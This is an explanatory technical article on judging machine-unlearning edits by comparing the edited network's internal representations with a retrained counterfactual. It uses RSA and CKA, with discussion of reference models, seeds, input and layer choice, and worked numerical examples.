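# Using representational similarity to judge whether an edited model matches one never trained on the target content

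## The question and the models being compared

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Developers may need it when people withdraw their records, when a licence turns out not to cover part of the data, or when the data is found to contain errors or harmful material. Deleting the records from the dataset doesn't change a network that has already trained on them. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data solves the problem but takes about as much computation as the first training run, so researchers have developed many ways to edit the network with less computation. The standard for these edits is the network that retraining would have produced. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be used to check an edited network against that standard by comparing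 the two networks' internal representations, as well as or instead of their outputs.

### One class out of ten

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on all ten and then has to remove the cats. There are now three models to keep apart:

- The original model, which trained on all ten classes.
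- The edited model, which is the original after an intervention to remove the cats.
- The counterfactual model, which is what the same training process yields from the other nine classes. If somebody actually runs that training, the result is a retrained model.

The cat photographs in the training data form the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Here the forget set is a whole class, but it can also consist of records scattered across every class, which is closer to what happens when individuals ask for deletion.

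In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) took about 155 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on nine CIFAR-10 classes, while none of the twelve edits they tried took more than seven minutes. Retraining on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, took 44 hours. Researchers can retrain models like these for a benchmark, but they usually can't retrain a large language model.

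Training also depends on random starting weights and a random data order, so two retraining runs produce different networks. Strictly speaking, the counterfactual is a population of models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) treats it that way, using ten retrained models as its reference.

### What the output tests measure

Most evaluations of unlearning measure only a model's answers. Forget-set accuracy and retain-set accuracy are the shares of those sets that the edited model classifies correctly, and the target for each is the retrained model's score. The target forget-set accuracy is zero when the forget set is every cat, because a model retrained on the other nine classes never answers "cat". It is much higher for a random sample of records, since the retrained model correctly classifies most new photographs of classes it was trained on. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*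 (2026) treats forget-set accuracy above the retrained model's as insufficient forgetting and accuracy below it as over-forgetting, which is also a detectable departure from the reference.

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) uses a version in which the evaluator trains a small classifier to tell the model's confidence scores on retain-set images from its scores on images outside the training data, then applies that classifier to the forget set. The more often the classifier labels forget-set images as unseen, the better the edit looks. Some evaluators also compare the edited model's full set of output probabilities with the retrained model's, since two models can pick the same class with very different confidence.

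An edit can do well on all of these measures while leaving almost the entire network unchanged. Jeon and colleagues demonstrated this with a ten-class ResNet-18. They froze everything except the last layer, a single linear step that turns internal features into class scores, so the earlier layers stayed identical to the original model's. They then trained the last layer to copy the original model's outputs, with the score for the forgotten class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. The edited model got every forget-set image wrong and kept its test accuracy close to the retrained model's. Of the six methods compared, it came closest to the retrained model on membership inference and second closest on output probabilities.

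Nobody proposes that as a serious method, but some serious methods have a similar result. Jeon and colleagues then froze the inner layers of each model, attached a new last layer and trained it on 2% of the data. This recovered at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class in the retrained model, but more than 82% in the models from three published edits. Kim and colleagues, who removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, also concluded that current methods mostly alter the final layer.

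If the model's answers are right, whether this matters depends on what happens to the model next. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, study a setting in which several organisations each hold part of the information about the same records and send internal activations to one another, so outsiders receive the inner layers' contents directly. Further training is a more common worry. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that when two models give the same outputs from different features, a single training step on their last layers can make their outputs differ. Both problems are less of a risk for a model that stays behind a fixed interface and is never fine-tuned.

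### Layers and activation matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit. An activation matrix records one layer's activations for a set of inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The layer just before the class scores in a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so running 1,000 photographs through the network produces a matrix of 1,000 rows and 512 columns for that layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, computed from the same inputs, and returns one number.

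Comparing weights directly doesn't work because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. The same is true of rotating the layer's activations if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Separate training runs arrive at different arrangements more or less at random.

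The columns of the edited and retrained models' activation matrices can't be matched one to one. The edited model usually keeps the original's arrangement of units because it started from the original's weights, but the retrained model's seventh unit has no particular relation to the edited model's seventh unit. RSA and CKA avoid this problem by using pairs of inputs. For each model, the evaluator measures how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of photographs. This produces a table with photographs along both sides and no units, so the two models' tables can be compared directly.

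### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Papers on unlearning often conflate three questions: whether the edited model has changed from the original, whether it resembles a model never trained on the target content, and whether the content is gone. Each question requires different evidence.

According to Yong and colleagues, comparing the edited model with the original measures how much it changed, while comparing it with retrained models shows whether the change is the kind that forgetting would produce. An edit can change a model a great deal without bringing it closer to the retrained ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the forget-set features of a model edited with UNSIR had a CKA of 0.017 with those of the retrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its retain-set accuracy fell to 28%. The unedited original scored 0.58 on the same comparison, and a freshly retrained model scored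 0.80.

Evaluators often plot the two similarities against each other. In *AI Engram* (2026), for instance, the best position is the corner with high similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original. Without a retrained model, evaluators can plot only similarity to the original. *POUR* (2025) offers a fallback score for this case, whose forgetting term is one minus the CKA to the original on the forget set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also compares language models with their originals. Evaluators can use these scores to answer the first question. Alone, *POUR*'s fallback term would give a high score to the kind of damage UNSIR causes.

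The counterfactual can have a feature that the original never had. Erasing things from the original won't produce such a counterfactual, so distance from the original may not be a fair stand-in for a comparison with it. Dolgova and colleagues show this with a toy dataset containing two signals that predict the label. One is an easy shortcut that works for every record. The other works in the retain set but is reversed in the forget set, and they scaled it so that the two groups cancel out. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, comes to rely on the second signal, while the shortcut fades to a negligible share.

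They then worked out the results of two common edits. Training the original on random labels for the forget set never reaches the right balance between the shortcut and the second signal. With a forget set of 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about fifty times as strong as the second signal, according to their formula. Gradient ascent, which pushes up the model's error on the forget set, does eventually reach the right balance, but in some regimes it takes nearly as long as retraining. This is a constructed case, and real datasets will rarely cancel so neatly, but it shows that distance from the original can't replace a comparison with the counterfactual in general.

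Researchers do not all agree that the answer to the second question must be yes. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared all three pairs of models layer by layer and found that an edited model does not necessarily end up closer to the retrained model than the original already was. It concludes that successful unlearning does not require reproducing the internal representations of retraining. That follows only if good output scores are enough to count as success, which is the point in dispute. Yong and colleagues take a middle position and call the comparison with retraining a diagnostic, not a requirement for every use. The best argument for caring about the comparison comes from training the models further on a new task. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and then trained a new last layer on each model to recognise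 flowers. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy. Of the eight edited models, the one that scored worst on a measure of missing retrained features reached 75%.

The third question is harder because the counterfactual itself can fail it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested a network retrained on nine CIFAR-10 classes with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to find what information is easy to extract from them. The network's own accuracy on the missing class was zero, but the probe's was 77%. (Jeon and colleagues' lower figure of 41% is probably due in large part to their using only 2% of the data.) With one class missing from CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model, at 85%, than on the original, at 75%. The probe probably works on missing classes because features that separate dogs, deer and trucks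 from one another also separate cats fairly well.

Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's probe accuracy from the edited model's and call the difference the forgetting gap. The gap is meant to show whether the edited model holds more information about the class than it would have if trained without it, which is a narrower question than whether the content is gone. The narrower question seems right for a deletion request. If the aim is to prevent anyone from getting a working cat detector out of the model, even a perfect match to the retrained model may fall far short of that.

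Similarity scores give only indirect evidence on the third question. If an edited model matched the counterfactual in every respect, a person could recover nothing from it that they couldn't also recover from the counterfactual. But a score summarises a whole layer in one number, so it can be high even though a small trace of the target content remains, or low because the edit did unrelated damage.

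Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, encountered the limits of this inference in models that had not been deliberately edited. They trained speech recognisers on German, switched them abruptly to French, and compared them with models trained on only one language. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as on shuffled audio. Yet RSA on German recordings showed that the first four of twelve layers stayed closer to a German-only model than French-only models were, by 8.3% on average late in training. Models that had started on English showed a similar excess of 6.3%, with overlapping error bars, so the scores could not distinguish a trace of German from a trace of Germanic sounds in general. A relearning test could, because models with early German training relearned the language 14% faster than models without it and kept an advantage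 over those that had started on a related language.

### Where the measures come from

RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computer models of the brain against recordings, but could not tell which unit in a model corresponded to which neuron or which point in a brain scan. Comparisons between people and between species had the same problem. So they compared tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of the raw activity. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, later implemented the method in software and described such a table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

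CKA comes from papers published in 2002 and 2012 on kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms that operate on similarities between examples. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied it to neural networks and credited the neuroscience literature as an inspiration. They asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar things, and found that CKA could match corresponding layers where earlier scores failed. CKA can therefore be used to compare an edited model with a retrained one, because those two also start from different random weights.

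Soon afterwards, researchers began using similarity to study forgetting, at first as an unintended effect of training. Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used layer similarity to find where a network loses an old task while it trains on a new one, and traced most of the loss to the layers nearest the output. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024) compared the feature spaces of edited and retrained classifiers, using measures other than CKA. Kim and colleagues applied CKA to this comparison at ImageNet scale in 2025, and in 2026 several groups working on image classifiers reported the edited model's CKA with both the original and retrained models.

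## Choosing the reference models, the inputs and the layers

Before computing any similarity score, an evaluator must choose a reference model, the inputs to run through the models and the layer whose activations to record. A poor choice of any of these can make a good edit look like a failure, or the reverse.

### Kinds of reference

The most direct way to obtain a counterfactual model is to retrain from scratch, using new random starting weights and the original training recipe on the retain set. Kim and colleagues took about 78 hours to retrain a ResNet-50 without 100 of ImageNet's classes. Edits that used only the forget set took about half an hour, and most of those that also used the retain set took between five and fifteen hours. The advantage of retraining is that target content can reach the model only through the retain set. However, the evaluator doesn't control the effects of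 chance, and small differences in the recipe can also arise. For instance, Kim and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data the same, so their retrained model received about a tenth fewer weight updates than the original.

Training takes less computation if the original and the reference both start from the same pretrained checkpoint, a saved model that has already had some general training, because the developer then repeats only the last stage. Kim and colleagues trained two newer image networks this way, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, with 30 passes over ImageNet instead of the ResNet-50's 182. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, applied the same approach to models that answer questions about pictures. They added new weights (about 0.1% of the total) to public models with about seven billion weights, and trained only the new ones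 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For the reference, they repeated this training with 100 of the questions left out.

This kind of reference shows what the model would have been like without some of its last-stage data, but not what it would have been like if the content had also been missing from pretraining. Khan and colleagues warn against treating theirs as a gold standard, because it depends on one training recipe and other models trained on the same retain set may be equally valid.

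If the target content is in the pretraining data, the proper counterfactual is a model pretrained on the same data minus the documents a filter flags. Pretraining it costs about as much as pretraining the original, so researchers can do this only for models small enough that they can afford a second run. Filters also miss some target documents, which stay in the reference model's training data, and delete some harmless ones, which makes the reference differ from the original in ways unrelated to the target. A filter for dangerous virology, for example, would probably remove some ordinary virology too. A model edited to remove only the dangerous part could then match the reference less closely than one whose knowledge of virology was damaged in general.

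When there is no counterfactual model, some evaluators use the original as a negative reference, counting low similarity to it as success. This requires no extra training. Kim and colleagues suggest that similarity to the original could stand in when retraining takes too much compute, and *POUR*'s fallback score uses this approach. The score is the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), of the forgetting term *a*, which is one minus the forget-set CKA to the original, and *b*, the retain-set CKA to the original. An edit that severely damages the whole model therefore scores badly because *b* is low.

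The highest score goes to an edit that makes the forget-set activations as different as possible from the original model's, but retraining doesn't do that. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yong and colleagues, the original and retrained models had a CKA of 0.58 on the forget set. A retrained model would therefore get only 0.42 for *a*, and at most 0.59 overall. An edit that completely scrambled the forgotten class's activations and changed nothing else would score close to 1.

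### Contaminated references

A retrained model may have been trained on the target content before retraining began. This is probably true of Kim and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which both started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of roughly 14 million images in about 21,000 categories. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K come from that collection. When Kim and colleagues retrained a Swin-T on 900 of those classes, the network had almost certainly already been trained on labelled pictures of the other 100, probably including many of the pictures in ImageNet-1K.

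Accuracy can't show whether a reference model saw the target classes in pretraining, because any network whose last layer was trained only on the other 900 classes scores zero on the missing ones. If the reference did see them, the comparison is still meaningful, but it tests whether the edited model resembles one that saw the classes in pretraining and not afterwards. An edit could match that reference perfectly while leaving everything from pretraining in place. Kim and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 from scratch, so its results are better evidence on whether edits produce something like a network that never saw the classes.

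Starting from pretrained weights can also leave a smaller difference for the evaluator to detect. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, removed five classes of trees from ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100, some from scratch and some from a public checkpoint. They measured how far apart the forget and retain images lay in the last layer before the class scores. This distance differed between the original and retrained models by 67% in the networks trained from scratch, but by only 22% in those that started from the checkpoint, which Tang and colleagues describe as leaving the measure no headroom. This could happen even if the checkpoint's training data had no trees, because general features learned from other pictures may already separate trees from the rest.

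Duplicates are another source of contamination. Khan and colleagues took some of their questions from MMBench, a public benchmark that repeats each question with its answer options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions. If a developer splits the rows at random, about half of the forget questions have a copy in the retain set, and the reference model trains on those copies. Khan and colleagues removed the copies by matching the question text, the options and a shrunken version of the picture. This matching works for exact repeats, but paraphrases and quotations in a large text collection are much harder to find.

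### Why an edited model stays close to its parent

Kim and colleagues expect a successful edit to produce a model that is more similar to the retrained model than to the original. *AI Engram* likewise treats high similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original as the best result. Even if the retrained model is a clean reference, these comparisons partly measure whether the models share starting weights, because the edited model inherits the original's weights while the retrained model may have started from different ones.

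A toy model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a layer's representation is the sum of three parts: a part *c* that every training run arrives at, a part *s* that depends on the random seed, and a part *f* that comes from the forget set. (The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and data order.) The models are then:

- The original, trained with seed 1: *c* + *s*₁ + *f*
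- A perfectly edited model: *c* + *s*₁
- A model retrained with seed 2: *c* + *s*₂

We also assume that the parts are at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add. If each seed part has squared length *S* and the forget-set part has squared length *F*, the edited model is at a squared distance of *F* from the original and 2*S* from the retrained model. It is therefore closer to the original whenever *F* is less than 2*S*, even though it contains nothing from the forget set.

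Real representations don't split up this neatly, but evidence suggests that the seed matters a great deal. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and varied how much training data the two had in common. In the line they fitted, CKA on test images rose from 0.45 for pairs with no shared data to 0.57 for pairs with identical data. The remaining gap between 0.57 and 1 is more than three times as large as the effect of sharing all the data, and most of it is presumably due to random differences between runs.

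One of Kim and colleagues' edits raised similarity to the retrained model from 0.898, the original model's score, to 0.916. It still failed the test because the edited model remained more similar to the original model than to the retrained one.

The toy model also suggests two fairer tests. The original model is at a squared distance of 2*S* + *F* from the retrained model, and a perfect edit reduces this to 2*S*, so the evaluator can check whether the edited model is closer to the retrained model than the original was. A second retrained model, with a third seed, would also be at 2*S* from the first, so a perfect edit should be about as similar to the retrained models as they are to one another. The range of scores among retrained models that differ only in their seed is the retrain-to-retrain spread, and measuring it takes several retrained models.

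With only one retrained model, it's easy to set the target too high. Kim and colleagues give the retrained model a similarity of 100% because they compare it with itself, but a second retrained model would also score below 100%. *AI Engram*'s corner has a related problem. If the CKA between the original and retrained models is 0.88, even an exact copy of the retrained model has a similarity of 0.88 to the original, which is far from the corner.

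Tang and colleagues trained more than one reference model and compared the models' weights as well as their features. Two independently retrained networks differed by 0.72 to 0.73 on the study's measure of relative error, and the unedited original differed from a retrained network by 0.75, so even a perfect edit could barely reduce the difference. Some edits increased it. Training on random labels for the forget set raised it to 0.82, and SalUn, a method that makes similar changes to selected weights only, raised it to 0.91.

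### Matched seeds

The developer can also deal with ancestry by giving the retrained model the original's seed. The retrained model then starts from the same weights and sees the remaining records in the same order, without the forget set. In the toy model, this makes *s*₂ equal to *s*₁, so a perfect edit coincides with the retrained model. It is then fair to ask whether the edited model is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

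In practice, matching is only partial. Removing the forget records changes the batches, so the two runs make different updates and can drift apart. Removing a class may also remove an output from the last layer, and the program may then draw different random numbers for whatever it initializes next. The common seed's effect is likely to shrink with longer training and a larger forget set. The evaluator also may not know the original model's seed. For example, some of the CIFAR classifiers in *AI Engram* come from a public model hub.

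Khan and colleagues' references share a checkpoint and a seed with the originals, so a good edit should have had a fair chance of matching them. They used six methods to produce 234 edited models, and 170 of these kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Of those 170, 132 came closer than the original to the reference's accuracy on the forget and retain questions. But 159 of the 170 had activations farther from the reference's than the original's were, and the other 11 were at most 2.2% closer. The median edit was 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the model and the questions.

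This result makes sense in the toy model. With a matched seed, the original model is at a squared distance of only *F* from the reference. An edit that removes *f* completely but has side effects of squared size *D* leaves the model farther from the reference than the original was whenever *D* is greater than *F*. Khan and colleagues' edits probably had side effects of this size, and they note that their distance grows with the size of the update.

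Each original had only one reference, so another reading is possible. A second reference trained with a different seed might also have been farther from the first than the original was. If it had been 13% to 31% farther, these edits would be within the normal variation between retrained models.

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by training several originals with different seeds, editing each one, and retraining a counterfactual for each seed. Each edited model can then be compared with its matched counterfactual and with the counterfactuals for the other seeds. The unmatched comparisons are useful because neither the original nor the edited model shares a seed with those counterfactuals, so a shared seed can't raise the similarity of either. This design requires two full training runs per seed, which is feasible for CIFAR-10 but not for a large language model.

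### Choosing the inputs

A similarity score describes two models only on the inputs that the evaluator ran through them. Different inputs answer different questions:

- With the forget records themselves, the score shows whether the edited model processes those particular records as the counterfactual does.
- New examples of the same content test whether broader knowledge of it has changed in the right way.
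- The retain set, or new examples like it, can reveal damage to things the edit should have left alone.
- Unrelated data shows whether the model's general features have changed, which matters if somebody is going to build on them.

The difference between the first two can be large. In four of Khan and colleagues' experiments, which used two of their three models, the original's accuracy on the forget questions was 18 to 21 percentage points higher than the reference's. When they rotated the answer options without changing the content, the gap fell to between 5 and 11 points. The originals had mostly memorised particular questions in a particular form, so an edit would have had little to remove on the rotated questions.

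Averaging over a broad set of inputs can hide a narrow edit. RSA and CKA work with pairs of inputs, and if a share *p* of the inputs is target content, the share of pairs that include any of it is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If the target is cats, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, about 19% of pairs in a random sample include a cat and only 1% consist of two cats. If the target is one of ImageNet's thousand classes, about 0.2% of pairs include it. The other pairs contain only retained photographs, and a careful edit should hardly change how the model relates these to one another, so a high overall score is almost guaranteed. *POUR* avoids this by computing CKA on the forget and retain sets separately.

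CKA computed on forget inputs alone can also mislead, because it subtracts each unit's average over the inputs and so misses any shift common to all of them. If an edit moved the activations for every cat by the same amount, perhaps onto those for the dogs, the cats-only CKA between the original and edited models would still be exactly 1. Detecting the shift requires pairs of one cat and one other photograph. A balanced mixture of forget and retain inputs includes such pairs, and its score can be reported next to the two separate scores.

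Unrelated inputs are a poor substitute for target content. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the amount of shared training data accounted for 98% of the variation in CKA on CIFAR-100 test images, but only 27% on pictures of handwritten digits.

They also varied how many classes the two models shared, which is closer to removing a class. As the overlap went from none to complete, the fitted CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 images but rose from 0.41 to 0.70 on the digits. An evaluator would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to features spreading over a wider range when the models share more classes. That explanation seems doubtful because CKA ignores the overall scale of the activations.

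### Checking that there is something to detect

Whatever the inputs, the original and the counterfactual must differ measurably on them, or an edit that does nothing will pass. Khan and colleagues proceed only if the original answers at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions correctly than the counterfactual does, which is roughly three standard errors with 100 questions. They also require the two models' accuracy on the retained questions to be within 3 points.

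Two of the planned experiments failed the first condition, with gaps of 14 and 13 points. The check also caught two deliberately introduced programming errors. In both cases, training finished normally but the model had not memorised the forget questions, so any later test of unlearning would have been meaningless.

A difference in accuracy doesn't guarantee a difference in activations, so similarity scores should be checked separately. On the chosen inputs, the original model should be less similar to the retrained models than the retrained models are to one another. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Yong and colleagues meet this condition by a wide margin.

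Removing random classes from a large dataset may not change the features a network learns very much. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because similar classes remain. A network trained without one breed of dog, for example, could learn much the same features from dozens of other breeds. They therefore also removed classes that resembled the test images. To choose them, they averaged a network's features over each class, ranked the ImageNet classes by similarity to the classes in the test collection, and took the top 100.

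One of their test collections was Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. When they removed random classes, a simple classifier using the retrained network's features reached 77% accuracy on it, compared with 80% using the original network's. When they removed the most similar classes, accuracy fell to 66%. Removing similar classes therefore gives an edit a much larger change to reproduce, which makes a failure easier to see. It is a deliberately hard case, though, and real deletion requests will often involve content with many similar examples in the retain set.

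### Early and late layers

The early layers of an image network respond mainly to edges and textures, which images of almost all classes share. Tang and colleagues measured how much the main directions of the forget images' activations overlapped with those of the retain images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block. Two well-trained networks should therefore have similar early layers even if only one was trained on the target classes, so a high similarity score there is weak evidence that an edit succeeded.

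Tang and colleagues removed the classes from a ResNet-50 without editing the first 35 or 40 of its roughly 50 layers, with better accuracy on everything else. They point out that this depends on the request, and that removing a colour or a texture would require changing earlier layers.

Late layers usually offer the most contrast, but a single late layer can mislead if the edit acts at just that point. The simpler version of *POUR* removes the direction associated with the forgotten class from the feature extractor's output, so the activations are identical to the original model's until that step. A second version trains the feature extractor itself to produce the changed activations. To tell the two versions apart, an evaluator has to look at several depths and compare each score with the retrain-to-retrain spread at the same layer, since the normal level of similarity varies with depth.

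### Pooling over tokens

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token. An activation matrix has only one row per input, so the evaluator also has to decide how to reduce each input's lists to one.

Activations can be taken from the last token or averaged over all the tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can draw on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next word from there. But if every prompt ends with the same punctuation or formatting, the last token's activations may reflect that ending more than the content. Averaging includes the tokens where the target content appears, but dilutes their effect. If an edit changes the activations at 5 positions out of 500, the average moves by only a hundredth of the mean change at those positions.

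Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the second-to-last layer, including the image tokens, which can number several hundred. An edit that changes the representations of only a few words in the question would barely affect such an average. It's sensible to report similarity for both the last token and the average, and also for the tokens of the target content, such as a person's name, if their positions are known.

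### Reporting only the best layer

With many layers and more than one way of pooling, some combination will often look good by chance. Suppose a model has 12 layers, each with a 5% chance of making a failed edit look successful. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but still more than 5%. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the layer before seeing any scores, or by reporting all the scores.

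Tuning the edit against the reference has a similar effect. For the best version of its edit, *AI Engram* chose one of 16 strength settings according to how closely the edited model's accuracies matched the retrained model's. Kim and colleagues chose the length of some of their edits using a combined score that includes CKA with the retrained model. This allows a fair comparison between methods if all of them are tuned the same way, but a developer who edits a model because retraining is too expensive has no retrained model to tune against. Researchers with several retrained models can tune against some and report similarity to the others.

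## Computing the similarity scores

After choosing the reference, inputs and layer, the evaluator has two activation matrices to compare, X from the edited model and Y from the counterfactual. Both must list the inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of units. RSA, CKA and the related scores need only these two matrices. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage over probes, which require labels and extra training.

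An example small enough to work by hand shows how the measures differ. Suppose the layer has two units and the evaluator uses four photographs, which produce these activations:

| Photograph | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Y is X with the first unit's activations doubled. If the second model's next layer gives that unit half the weight, the two models behave identically from there on. It isn't obvious whether an evaluator should count the doubling as a difference, and its effect on the similarity score depends on the measure.

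### Centring the columns

Before computing CKA, CCA or Procrustes distance, the evaluator subtracts each column's average over the inputs from that column, so that every unit averages zero. The columns in the example already average zero.

Skipping centring can make almost any two models look alike if their activations have large averages. If we add 10 to every activation in both matrices, centring removes the addition and linear CKA stays at 0.86. Without centring, it rises to 0.999 because all the rows point in nearly the same direction. Real activations often have large averages because units in many networks output only zero or positive numbers.

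*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) introduced the centred version to predict how well a kernel would perform from its similarity to the correct labels. On one of the paper's five datasets, the centred score had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, while the uncentred score had a correlation of −0.45. The gap was smaller on the other four datasets and negligible on two of them.

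Some papers omit or misstate the centring step in print. The CKA formula in *POUR* has no centring, but a later proposition assumes centred matrices, so the omission may be only in the notation. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) stores inputs as columns but describes subtracting the mean from each column. Taken literally, that would subtract each photograph's average over the units and give a CKA of 0.90 in our example. It's safer to remember the rule as subtracting each unit's average over the inputs.

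### RSA

RSA starts with a table of distances between inputs for each model. With squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of squared differences between two rows, the example gives:

| Pair of photographs | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 2 | 5 |

The evaluator then lists the distances above the diagonal of each table, so that each pair appears once, and correlates the two lists. If *d* and *e* are the two models' distances for a pair, and *d̄* and *ē* are their averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is

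Σ(*d* − *d̄*)(*e* − *ē*) / √[Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² × Σ(*e* − *ē*)²]

Here that is 13.33 / √(5.33 × 105.33), or 0.56.

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks of the distances instead. On the example, Spearman's rank correlation is 0. In X, the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 tie for farthest apart. In Y, 1–2 is the farthest pair and 3–4 the closest, so the agreement on 1–2 and the disagreement on 3–4 cancel. Kendall's τ_A, which Nili and colleagues prefer when a model predicts many ties, is also 0. They recommend ranks mainly because a brain scan may distort distances in unknown ways. An evaluator who can read activations directly has much less reason to discard the sizes of the distances.

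The choice of score often matters less with many inputs than it does here. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similar people's brain responses to scenes were, region by region, and then repeated the analysis with other scores. Across regions, Pearson RSA had a correlation of 0.99 with Spearman RSA and 0.91 with CKA. The scores therefore ranked the regions in mostly the same order, though their values could still differ.

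The choice of distance can matter more. Using ordinary Euclidean distance instead of its square changes the example's score only from 0.56 to 0.53. But cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two rows, gives a perfect score of 1, because doubling the first unit happens not to change the angles between these photographs' rows.

The distance also determines which changes to the activations don't affect the score, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Euclidean distances stay the same if we rotate all the activations or add the same vector to every row. Multiplying all the activations by one number changes the distances but not the correlation between the two lists. Correlation distance, which is popular in neuroscience, is one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, and it changes under rotation. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, photograph 1 becomes (0.71, 0.71), and its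 correlation with the other rows is undefined because its two numbers are equal. Correlation distance is therefore a risky choice for comparing an edited model with a retrained one.

Pearson correlation also misses any difference that adds the same amount to every distance, because it subtracts the average distance. Suppose a model has memorised each photograph separately, using an extra unit that is 1 for that photograph and 0 for the others. This adds 2 to every squared distance between photographs. If we compare X with a copy of X that has four such units, RSA is exactly 1, while linear CKA is 0.97. Real memorisation is unlikely to be so uniform, but an evaluator who runs RSA on the forget set alone could miss some of the memorisation that a deletion request is meant to remove.

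### Linear and kernel CKA

For centred matrices, the standard formula for linear CKA, from Kornblith and colleagues, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula gives the cosine between two tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each of which has one row and one column per input. The inner product of two rows is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. In X, each photograph has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with its opposite and 0 with the other two. In Y, the 1 and −1 become 4 and −4 for photographs 1 and 2.

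To get the cosine, we multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the tables' lengths. The sum is 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20, and the lengths are √8 and √68, so CKA is 20/√544, or 0.86.

The formula above avoids building those tables, which is useful when there are many inputs. For 50,000 photographs, XXᵀ has 2.5 billion entries, but with 512 units in each model, XᵀY has only about 262,000. If there are more units than inputs, using the tables takes less computation.

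*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* prints the formula with both norms in the denominator squared. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper describes the score as unaffected by uniform scaling, but the printed formula's result changes with scaling. The printed formula gives 0.04 for our example and 0.125 for X compared with itself. Checking that a matrix has a CKA of 1 with itself is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

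Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if we rotate either model's activations, multiply them all by one positive number or add the same vector to every row. Comparing separately trained models requires invariance to rotation, but all three invariances can hide damage. If an edit divided the last hidden layer's activations by ten, its CKA with the unedited layer would still be 1, although the class scores would be much closer together and the model far less confident. A rotation that the next layer's weights don't undo could change the answers completely. Evaluators should therefore check outputs as well, even when the CKA is 1.

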